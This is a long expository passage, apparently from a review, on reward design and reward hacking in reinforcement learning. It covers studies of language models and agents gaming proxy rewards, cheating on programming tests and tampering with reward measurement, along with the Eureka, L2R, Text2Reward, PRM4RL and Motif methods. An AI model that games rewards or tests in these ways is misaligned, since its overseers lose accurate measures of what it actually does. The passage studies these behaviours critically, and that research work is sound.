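They also checked whether their proxies were simply bad ones by comparing proxy and true rewards across 30 rollouts of a given policy. The two were usually positively correlated, even for policies that had trained to a high proxy reward. A positive correlation therefore does not rule out reward hacking, because it describes the rollouts of one policy and training changes the policy. However, the study's most vivid failure came from its worst proxy, average speed, which was the only one with a negative correlation.

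Two entries in the table need qualifying. With the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after a period in which both rewards improved. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they assume the patient wants the cheapest treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, but a patient with a different goal might be pleased with the result.

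Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to look at an image and either answer a question about it or refuse. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model, used as a judge, classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking. Even so, the largest model did worse than it had before this training in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also compared responses with a reference answer reduced the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%.

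*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models gave the larger trained models higher scores. But of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met during training, the share that the panel judged unmet grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training on the visible reward in simple grid worlds reliably raised that reward but did not improve the hidden safety score, which sometimes fell.

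Tests of finished models on programming tasks give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in stronger models. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that the evidence on frequency is mixed, though the methods have become more sophisticated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, since the models also differ in training and architecture.

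The design of the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a program can pass every test without cheating, and a stronger model is more likely to write one that does. The traffic task resembles Zhong and colleagues' tests, because cars that merge properly cannot achieve the highest average speed. Greater capability helps an agent find both intended solutions and exploits, and its behavior then depends largely on which earns a higher reward.

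An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this reading. The more tightly its researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, the sooner two small language models went back to hacking. Thaman (2026) likewise found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks exploited more on harder ones. Yao and colleagues' results fit less well, since their reward favoured refusing and the larger models still hacked less. This may be because these models could already answer questions before training, whereas Pan and colleagues' networks learned their behaviour from the proxy.

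### Where the mismatch comes from

A proxy can leave out something that matters. Omitting the kitchen did no harm as long as the robot cleaned whole rooms, but omitting the bedroom as well did, because those two rooms are together worth more than the attic. The damage can be far larger when the agent has limited resources to divide, because it gains by taking time or money away from whatever the reward leaves out. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that covers only some of the relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out how unpopular such a policy might be. The driving rewards in the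 previous section also had gaps of this kind.

Wrong weights do harm only when they are wrong enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy never ranks a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3. The designer would need to know the kitchen's value fairly well to tell these cases apart. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with network size, wrong weights led to a drop in true reward in one case out of four, and other faults did so in four out of five. These are too few cases to show that wrong weights matter less than other faults, especially since the experiments did not make the faults equally severe.

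Sometimes the agent can influence the measurement. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the reward model by learning to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. A reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects show up in the state, but the designer would have to anticipate it.

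Adding a missing consideration to a reward can make it worse. Yao and colleagues added a bonus for citing visual evidence and used keywords to check for it. Compared with a reward that checked only the answer, this raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. In a separate task about charts, where a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, hacking went down.

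Some goals are beyond any reward that depends only on single states and actions. Suppose a robot paints two rooms, each either white or blue, and the owner wants them to match but doesn't mind which colour they are. Let $a_w$ and $a_b$ be the rewards for painting the attic white or blue, and $b_w$ and $b_b$ the rewards for the bedroom. The totals for the two matching results and for the two mismatched results are

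$$(a_w + b_w) + (a_b + b_b) = (a_w + b_b) + (a_b + b_w).$$

Since the two sides are always equal, no choice of numbers can make both matching results score higher than both mismatched ones. When the robot paints the bedroom, the reward needs some record of the attic's colour, just as the cube reward needed a timer.

David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that rewards on states and actions cannot express every ranking of policies or of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked from worst to best in 24 ways, but only 12 of these rankings can come from a reward function.

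It is easier to design a reward that ranks one chosen behaviour highest. The owner could give a reward of 1 for each white room and 0 for each blue room, and a good learner would paint both rooms white. But the reward would still rank the other outcomes wrongly, which matters when the robot can't achieve the best one. If there were only enough white paint for one room, the robot would get 1 for a mismatched pair and 0 for two blue rooms, even though the owner would prefer two blue rooms.

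### When imperfect proxies work

OpenAI's account of the boat acknowledges that imperfect proxies often work well, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. A reward can even do better for being different from the goal, as the penalty for thirst did in the food-and-water grid. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues paid agents to survive while shooting as little as possible, although they judged them by the game score. Larger networks generally flew more skilfully, survived longer and picked up more points by passing checkpoints. Both measures depended on the same skill. (A few agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.)

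Limiting what the agent can do may keep it away from the bad policies. The smaller neural networks controlling traffic never left their cars on the ramp. When Pan and colleagues made the agent's control of acceleration coarser, it earned about the same proxy reward and a higher true reward. But the limits have to exclude the bad policies, and the theorem does not guarantee that keeping only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies will do so.

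Stopping early can also help. In the study of medical questions, training to the end lowered the panel's reward by only 0.45% to 1.81% compared with stopping at the best moment. Slower learning reduced hacking somewhat in an extreme test by Yao and colleagues, where the reward was 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. The algorithm that learned this reward fastest ended with hacking rates of 67% to 68%, and the slowest with 48% to 53%.

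Choosing the right moment requires knowing when the true reward starts to fall. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the fall without measuring the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already approved. Their three detectors scored between 53% and 71% on the traffic task that rewarded average speed, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%. Each did better on some of the other tasks, but none was reliable on all of them.

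Designers can also revise the proxy when they see it fail, as in trial-and-error tuning. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, and Thaman cut exploit rates by 88% by closing off shortcuts in the test environment. But revision depends on someone noticing the failure, and a sudden drop may first appear in an agent larger than any the designer has observed. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

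## The Eureka procedure

Eureka automates the trial and error that reward designers usually do by hand. A language model, GPT-4, writes 16 reward functions for a task, and a simulated robot trains on each. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores highest on the fitness function, and GPT-4 revises it using a summary of the training. Ma and colleagues compared the results with rewards that researchers had written for the same tasks, and described Eureka as a "human-level" reward designer.

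### The steps of a run

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot can observe, such as joint angles and the positions of objects. This code goes into the prompt with a short description of the task, for example "To make the ant run forward as fast as possible".
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards, each without seeing the others.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
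4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the candidate with the highest score wins the round.
5. The winning code goes back into the prompt with a reward reflection, a text summary of how each reward component and the fitness score changed during training. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions, and the process returns to step 3.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran Eureka five times per task, with up to 16 candidates in each round, for a maximum of 400 candidates per task. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

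Many first drafts crash, which is one reason to write 16 at a time. If each had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. In every environment the researchers tried, at least one of GPT-4's first 16 programs ran. But extra samples help only if the model can sometimes write code that runs. In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues note that the older GPT-3.5 never produced a working program for Anymal, a four-legged robot.

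The prompts contain general advice on writing rewards, but nothing about the particular task apart from its description. GPT-4 has to return each component separately as well as the total, and may use only variables that appear in the supplied code. The revision prompt adds three rules for reading the reflection:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
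- If a component is much larger than the others, bring it into a similar range.

Each revision starts from the best reward of the latest round, and the prompt omits all earlier rewards. If the best reward in round 3 scores lower than the best in round 2, round 4 therefore still builds on the round 3 reward, although Eureka keeps the round 2 reward as its best result so far.

Each candidate gets only one training run, so luck affects which one is selected. If 16 equally good rewards had scores that varied by chance around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of the 16 would score about 11.8 on average. To get a fairer figure for the final reward, the researchers trained five new policies on it and averaged their scores.

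### A reward and its revision

In one of the test tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand called the Shadow Hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. When it succeeds, it gets a new target, and its fitness is the number of successes in a row. In one run, the first round's winner was a very short program. In simplified form:

```python
def reward(object_rot, goal_rot):
    mismatch = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
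    return exp(-20 * mismatch)
```

The two inputs are quaternions, each a set of four numbers that describes an orientation. When they are identical, their dot product and the reward are both 1. The reward falls to 0.71 when the object is 30 degrees off and to 0.05 when it is 90 degrees off.

The reflection gave GPT-4 ten snapshots of the training. The rotation reward had risen from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second snapshot and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. Successes in a row climbed steadily from 0 to 8.83, with a peak of 9.29. GPT-4 called the rotation component mostly adequate and added a penalty for large angular velocities, to make the spinning more stable:

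```python
    speed = norm(object_angvel)
    penalty = exp(-10 * (speed - 5)) if speed > 5 else 0
    return exp(-20 * mismatch) - penalty
```

The score rose by 12%, from 9.29 to 10.43. However, GPT-4's penalty has nearly the opposite of its intended effect. It falls from 0.90 at a speed of 5.01 to 0.37 at 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at 6, so the hand loses reward for turning the object slightly too fast but almost none for turning it much too fast. The gain may also be partly luck. *RF-Agent* (2026), which introduces a rival search method, reports standard deviations of 0.91 and 1.23 across repeated trainings on this task, about the size of the improvement.

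GPT-4 made better use of the reflection in a second example, in which a humanoid robot learned to run. The reward was the exponential of the robot's speed plus the exponential of its torso height. During training, the speed component grew from about 1 to more than 200, while the height component stayed near 3.3. The fitness score, which is the robot's forward speed, would not have revealed this imbalance on its own. GPT-4 detected that the height component was flat and rebalanced the two by dividing speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials. At a speed of 4, this reduces the speed component from 55 to 2.2. GPT-4 also added a penalty for using energy, and fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

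### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including a quadcopter, a robot arm and several walking robots. Nine tasks come with the simulator Isaac Gym, and each has its own fitness function, such as running speed or how long a pole stays balanced. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of two-handed tasks such as passing objects or opening a bottle, and use success rate as their fitness function. GPT-4's training data probably contained little about either benchmark, because both came out around or after its cut-off date.

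The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with three alternatives. The first was the dense reward written for each benchmark task by the researchers who designed it. The second was the fitness function itself, which is a sparse reward on most tasks. The third was Language to Rewards (L2R), a method that Wenhao Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. In L2R, one language model fills in a template describing the robot's motion, and another turns this description into calls to reward components that people have written in advance.

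L2R did about as well as Eureka on easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on hard ones. Eureka was ahead after its first round, when both methods had used the same number of samples. The comparison depends on how well the researchers set up L2R, because they had to write its templates and components themselves. They acknowledge that these choices can change its performance drastically. But they built the components from the human-written rewards where they could, which should have helped L2R.

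Because the Isaac Gym tasks use different units, the researchers converted the scores to a common scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

The normalised score is 0 for a method that does as well as the sparse reward and 1 for a method that does as well as the human-written reward, as long as the human-written reward beats the sparse one. *RF-Agent* includes raw scores from a rerun of Eureka with the newer model GPT-4o. With the Shadow Hand, the sparse reward scored 0.04, the human-written reward 8.56 and Eureka 12.27. Eureka's normalised score is therefore (12.27 − 0.04) / (8.56 − 0.04) = 1.44, which means its gain over the sparse reward was 44% larger than the human-written reward's.

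The normalised score is unreliable when the human reward does hardly better than the sparse one, because its denominator is the difference between them. In the same rerun, a robot arm had to open a cabinet drawer. The sparse reward scored 0.04, the human reward 0.11 and Eureka's reward 0.52, so Eureka's normalised score was 0.48 / 0.07, or about 6.9. Eureka averaged 2.00 over all seven tasks in the rerun, but would have averaged about 1.2 without the drawer task.

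Ma and colleagues had the same problem, with one drawer reward scoring 11.98. Before averaging over the 29 tasks, they raised negative scores to 0 and lowered scores above 3 to 3. The average improvement was 52%. The upper limit lowers this average, since the drawer score alone would otherwise have added 31 percentage points. The lower limit raises it, because a reward that does worse than the sparse one counts as equal to it.

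A 52% improvement on this scale does not mean that robots succeed 52% more often. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, by Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), gives average success rates for the 20 two-handed tasks. Their method reached 0.59, which they describe as 4% above Eureka and 13% above the human rewards. That would put Eureka ahead of the human rewards by about 5 percentage points if these percentages are relative, or 9 if they are absolute.

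The other headline result is that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks". NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked, repeated this in its announcement as "more than 80%". But the 83% includes ties. According to the paper's results section, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. The human rewards did better on the other five. Ties are especially likely on easy tasks. If two rewards both teach a robot to keep a pole balanced until time runs out, they tie at the maximum score.

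### Which parts of the procedure matter

Ma and colleagues tested whether revision helps by comparing the best of 32 first-draft reward functions from GPT-4 with the result of two ordinary rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on both benchmarks. Ma and colleagues conclude that revision is indispensable, which is a strong claim for a test with so few samples. The test does not show whether 80 first drafts could match five full rounds.

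They also tried leaving the individual reward components out of the reflection, so that GPT-4 saw only how the fitness score changed during training. This lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%, with the largest drops for robots whose state has many variables. They averaged this result over separate runs of Eureka but used the best run in their other experiments, so the 28.6% is not directly comparable with the 52%.

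Eureka's results also depend on the language model. With GPT-3.5, Eureka scored lower but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks. In the rerun for *RF-Agent*, it averaged 0.63 with the small model GPT-4o-mini, which is worse than the human rewards. Changing the simulator was less of a problem. On a humanoid running task in MuJoCo, where the code describes the robot's state quite differently, Eureka's reward led to a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the human reward.

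### How the rewards differ from human ones

To check whether GPT-4 had simply reproduced the human rewards with different variable names, Ma and colleagues recorded every step of training under a Eureka reward, calculated the human reward for the same steps, and measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, even though the Eureka reward performed much better. The researchers suggest that human rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible ones, which leaves more room for different and better rewards.

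A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two rewards favour different behaviour. The potential-based terms described earlier change the reward at each step without changing which policy is best. Nor does a negative correlation have to come from a clever idea. One of the researchers' examples is a Shadow Hand reward with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. Let $c$ be the dot product of the object's quaternion and the target's. The rotation part of the reward is

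$$\exp\big(-0.5\,\min(c,\;1-c)\big).$$

A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so the object matches the target whether $c$ is 1 or −1. The table compares this formula with the earlier short program as it stood before GPT-4 added the penalty.

| Orientation of the object | $c$ | Short program | Negatively correlated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the target, same sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
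| 120 degrees off | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.78 |
| 180 degrees off | 0 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Matches the target, opposite sign | −1 | 0.000000002 | 1.65 |

Both formulas have mistakes. The short program gives almost no reward for half of the ways to describe a perfect match. The other formula gives as much reward for an object that is 180 degrees off as for one kind of perfect match. According to a comment in its code, taking the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but the value can fall to −1. This mistake happens to give the highest reward to a correct orientation. Ma and colleagues present their negatively correlated rewards as evidence that Eureka can discover new design principles, but this reward looks more like a mostly harmless bug.

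### Starting from a human reward

Eureka can also start from an existing reward instead of GPT-4's first drafts. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, and on every one the resulting reward was better than both the human reward and the one Eureka had written from scratch.

In one task, the hands have to throw an object from one palm to the other. If $d$ is the object's distance from its goal and $r$ is its rotation error, the human reward and GPT-4's revision are

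$$R_{\text{human}} = \exp(-10\,d - 0.2\,r), \qquad R_{\text{revised}} = \exp(-12.5\,d - 0.1\,r).$$

Only two numbers changed, but the success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. GPT-4 wrote that the rotation component had stayed flat during training, so it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance component unchanged. The code instead halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. This may well be a sensible change if the hands weren't learning to control rotation anyway. Eureka kept the change because of its score, which does not depend on whether the explanation is right.

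On another task, with a kettle and a bucket, the success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91. The human-written reward had penalised distance between the hands and the two handles so heavily that bringing the kettle to the bucket hardly affected the total. GPT-4 kept the same variables and shifted most of the weight to the kettle's position.

Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter for a task but are less good at combining them into a reward. Both examples fit this, as does the food-and-water study by Booth and colleagues, where participants had to set only four numbers and often got them wrong.

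### Pen spinning

Ma and colleagues chose pen spinning as a task that had no existing reward. The Shadow Hand has to turn a pen through a repeating pattern as many times as possible. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and the hand trained on it. Training then continued with the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence that made up one spin. Each time the hand reached a target, the next one appeared, and the sequence repeated until time ran out.

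After both stages, the hand could spin the pen many times in a row. A policy trained on either stage alone could not complete a single spin. The researchers designed the two-stage curriculum and the sequence of targets themselves, while Eureka supplied a good reward for turning a pen to a given orientation.

Ma and colleagues say that pen spinning cannot be achieved through manual reward design, but they did not test a human-written reward with the same curriculum. That comparison would have been natural because the benchmark already had a human-written reward for turning a cube in the same hand. NVIDIA went further and announced that the hand could spin a pen as well as a human, although the experiment included no human pen spinners.

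### Is the design "human-level"?

One disadvantage for Eureka in the tests was that the benchmarks' training settings suit the human rewards. Ma and colleagues think this may explain why training on Eureka's rewards went less smoothly.

In other ways Eureka has the advantage. It can train on up to 400 candidate rewards per task, and it chooses among them using the same fitness function that decides the final comparison. Nobody knows how many versions the benchmark's developers tried. One of their rewards contains many disabled lines of code, which suggests some trial and error, but probably not hundreds of attempts. They may also have stopped once the robot learned the task, since they had no reason to maximize the score.

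The results depend on this search. On both benchmarks, the best rewards from the first round did worse on average than the human ones, and Eureka's rewards did better only in later rounds. Sarukkai and colleagues report that Eureka needed 48 candidates to match the human rewards on the two-handed tasks. "Human-level" therefore describes the performance of GPT-4 combined with dozens of training runs and an exact measure of success.

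A fairer test would give people the same number of training runs as Eureka. Another would let a simple program adjust the weights in the human rewards for as long as Eureka searches. Such a program could have found the throwing reward above, which differs from the human one in only two numbers. Without these tests, it is hard to tell how much of Eureka's lead comes from GPT-4's knowledge and how much from trying so many rewards.

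The distinction may not matter to many users. If computing time is cheap and an expert's time is not, an overnight search that produces a better reward is useful however it finds that reward. Eureka's advantage over human-written rewards has also held up on newer tasks. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms, and it reached a success rate of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the human-written dense rewards.

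### What people still have to provide

Eureka automates choosing the reward's variables, writing its components, setting their weights and interpreting the training results. People still describe the task, build the simulator, choose the learning algorithm and write the fitness function. The fitness function is the most important of these because it determines which candidate rewards are kept. Eureka is therefore a supervised search, in which a measure of success guides each revision.

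Several of the benchmark's fitness functions leave out part of the task. According to its description, the kettle task is to pour water from the kettle into the bucket, but the fitness function checks only whether the kettle's spout is within 0.05 (presumably metres) of the bucket. The success rate of 0.91 therefore measures how often the spout got close enough, whether or not any water reached the bucket. In the description of the bottle task, the hands must cooperate so that the cap doesn't fall, but the fitness function checks only that the cap is far enough from the bottle, so a robot that threw the cap across the room would pass.

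The description and the fitness function can contradict each other. Two tasks are both described as closing an open door, but in the paper's list, one fitness function requires the door handles to be less than 0.5 apart and the other requires them to be more than 0.5 apart. If the list is correct, GPT-4 was told to write rewards for closing the door in both tasks, but in one of them the search kept the rewards that left the door open.

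Eureka cannot correct a fitness function that doesn't capture the goal, and a better search may only find more ways to exploit it. In one of the humanoid tasks that Lee and colleagues used, the robot had to push a package gently to a target location. With Eureka's reward, it learned to throw the package there, which counted as a success.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a fitness function that people can easily define, and that some behaviour, such as running with a stable gait, is hard to express this way. For these cases, they tried replacing the automatic reflection with written comments from a person watching the robot.

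## What the model is given and what it writes

Eureka gives GPT-4 part of the simulator's source code and lets it write any program that uses the variables in that code. Other methods restrict what the model writes or show it less of the environment. These choices affect which goals a reward can describe and which mistakes the model can make.

### Filling in a template

Language to Rewards (L2R), one of the methods that Ma and colleagues compared with Eureka, restricts the model tightly. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, use rewards of the form

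$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ is the gap between some quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, and a target $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the weight. People write the terms and preset the weights. The language model sets the targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

Suppose a user tells a four-legged robot to stand on its back feet. GPT-4 first fills in a form about the motion, with blanks for body height, tilt and so on, and then turns the form into function calls. The prompt gives the body height as 0.3 metres on all fours and about 0.65 metres upright, so sensible targets are a height of 0.65 metres and a tilt of 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. With squared penalties and the preset weights of 1.0 for height and 0.6 for tilt, a robot on all fours scores $-(1.0 \times 0.35^2 + 0.6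 \times 1.57^2) \approx -1.6$ on these two terms, and an upright robot scores 0.

L2R uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner simulates possible movements a short way ahead, picks the best and keeps replanning, so the user can watch the result and correct it straight away. Yu and colleagues found that L2R could reliably do 90% of 17 test tasks, compared with 50% for a system that combined ready-made skills, such as walking at a given speed. Without the form, GPT-4 often wrote drawer-opening rewards that rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

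A person can check an L2R reward at a glance, because it is a handful of function calls with a few numbers in each. But someone has to write a new form for each type of robot, and the reward can describe only what the form covers. The form for the robot arm lists an apple, a banana, a box, a bowl, a drawer and a faucet. It also cannot make the reward change over time.

### Writing free code

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) has GPT-4 write the whole reward function in Python, as Eureka does, but gives it a hand-written summary of the environment and uses no automatic search. Free-form code can include conditions and geometry that a template leaves out. When the researchers adapted L2R's prompt for comparison, it worked on only two tasks in the ManiSkill2 benchmark. It worked poorly with objects like a swivel chair, whose shape a single point cannot represent.

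On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards. They also generated rewards for six new behaviours of simulated walking robots, including a backflip. The researchers judged from video that the policies trained on these rewards succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs.

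In some experiments, the prompt also included an expert's reward for a similar task. The resulting reward for picking up a cube and moving it to a goal had the same structure as the expert's but different weights, and it trained a better policy. Xie and colleagues concluded that language models can tune weights, but the printed code suggests that GPT-4 copied them. The generated pick-and-move reward gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same numbers as the expert's reward for lifting a cube. The generated lifting reward uses 5 and 1, the numbers in the expert's pick-and-move reward.

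A programmer can read and edit this kind of reward. Generating it takes a few model calls, and evaluating it during training takes almost no compute. But the policy that earns the highest reward may not do the task.

### Measuring progress

PRM4RL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, is a compromise between templates and free code. The language model writes a measure of progress, and a fixed formula turns it into a reward. In a single response, GPT-4o does three things:

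1. It splits the task into subtasks. For moving an object to a goal, these are "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object".
2. It writes a function that works out from the current state which subtask the robot is on, counting from 0.
3. It writes a score from 0 to 1 for progress within each subtask. Total progress $\Phi(s)$ is the subtask's number plus this score, so a robot halfway through the third subtask should have $\Phi = 2.5$.

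The reward is then

$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \mathbb{I}(s_{t+1})\, r_{\text{bonus}},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the new state meets the success condition and 0 otherwise. This is potential-based shaping with a success bonus as the base reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from 2.5 to 2.6 earns 0.074, and slipping back costs 0.125. The policy also receives the name of the current subtask, which a text encoder converts into numbers.

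Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and five from ManiSkill, with five training runs each. It outperformed Text2Reward, the expert rewards and their version of ELLM, which rewards only finishing subtasks, on nearly all of them. On two hard tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. For seven of the 15 tasks, the Text2Reward programs were written by GPT-4 in 2023, so part of PRM4RL's advantage may come from using a newer language model. The comparison did not include Eureka.

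Most of the benefit seems to come from the reward. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers kept the subtask names but used the expert reward. Removing the names slowed training, but the method still beat Text2Reward.

They also tried using $\Phi$ itself as the reward at every step. The success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. Their example progress function shows how this can happen. The table applies it to an object that starts 20 centimetres from its goal.

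| Situation | Progress $\Phi$ |
|---|---|
| Hand 60 cm from the object | 0 |
| Hand 35 cm from the object | 0 |
| Hand near the object and 25 cm above it, object untouched | 1.5 |
| Object lifted 1 cm, still 20 cm from the goal | −17 |
| Object 12 cm from its start and 8 cm from the goal | 2.33 |
| Object at the goal | 1 |

The hand's approach to the object earns nothing because the code compares the hand's distance from the object with its distance from the object's starting position, and the two are equal until the object moves. The −17 comes from dividing the remaining distance to the goal by the distance the object has moved so far instead of by the original distance. GPT-4o also set progress at the goal to 1, although its own counting rule would give 4.

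An agent that received $\Phi$ at every step would get more reward for holding the object 8 centimetres from the goal than for delivering it. With the shaping formula, the mistakes cancel over a whole run, and delivery remains the best policy. Learning to deliver the object would still be hard, because the agent gets no guidance towards it and loses about 18 points for lifting it. It is hard to see how this program could have trained a good policy, so the experiments may have used a different one.

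### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues write that the best policy under their reward still maximises the success rate. More precisely, it maximises the discounted success bonus, however success is defined. If the success condition is wrong, a good progress function helps the robot learn the wrong behaviour sooner. In the environment summary for the example above, success means the object is within 7 centimetres of the goal. A robot that knocks the object into this zone, or holds it there without letting go, receives the bonus even though the last subtask is to release the object.

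Discounting can also favor a faster but less reliable policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single bonus of 1 for success, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time after 20 steps has an expected return of 0.74, while one that always succeeds but takes 40 steps gets 0.67. If runs can end, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end, a condition missing from Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

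As with any potential-based shaping, a bad progress function can only slow learning, whereas a mistake in freely written reward code can also change which policy is best.

### Letting the model judge behaviour

A language model can also supply rewards without writing any code. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues had the user describe the desired behaviour once, in words or with a few examples. During training, GPT-3 judged the agent's behaviour against this description, and its judgement became the reward. One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A user could ask for an agent that rejects unfair offers without writing a formula for "unfair". To check GPT-3's judgements, the researchers still had to write reward functions that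 represented what users wanted.

This method can handle goals that are easy to describe but hard to program. However, the model has to keep answering throughout training. A robot that trains for 15 million steps in runs of 500 steps needs 30,000 judgements, even at one per run. The user can read the prompt but can't tell from it how the model will judge a borderline case.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, reduced the cost by collecting the judgements before training. They used NetHack, a dungeon game that shows short messages such as "The door opens." on 10% to 20% of its screens. The language model Llama 2 read pairs of messages from recorded games and chose the more promising one, or neither. The researchers then trained a small neural network to give each message $o$ a score $r(o)$ that fitted these choices:

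$$P(o_1 \text{ preferred to } o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}.$$

For example, scores of 1 and −1 mean that Llama 2 should prefer the first message 88% of the time. During training, the agent receives the score of each message it triggers as a reward, if the score is above a threshold. The reward is smaller when a message repeats within the same game, so that the agent doesn't keep triggering it.

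An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Changing the prompt to favour gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, and changing it to favour combat led to 150% more kills. But the reward is a neural network, which is harder to inspect than code. Klissarov and colleagues listed the messages that each reward scored highest, and the list for the gold-collecting agent includes "In what direction?", which has no obvious connection to gold.

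### Combining two rewards

Klissarov and colleagues also combined Motif's reward with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then to stay near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. This earned the reward because the game's success check depended on the character's appearance.

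The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to good behaviour alone lead to bad behaviour when combined. But the Oracle reward was itself flawed, because it also rewarded the agent for finding a hallucinated Oracle. An agent trained on it alone didn't exploit the flaw, but it didn't learn to find the real Oracle either. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight well enough to exploit the flaw. When the researchers changed the check to exclude hallucinations, the combined reward still worked, though with a lower success rate. Rewording Llama 2's prompt also led the agent to look for the real Oracle, even with the original check.

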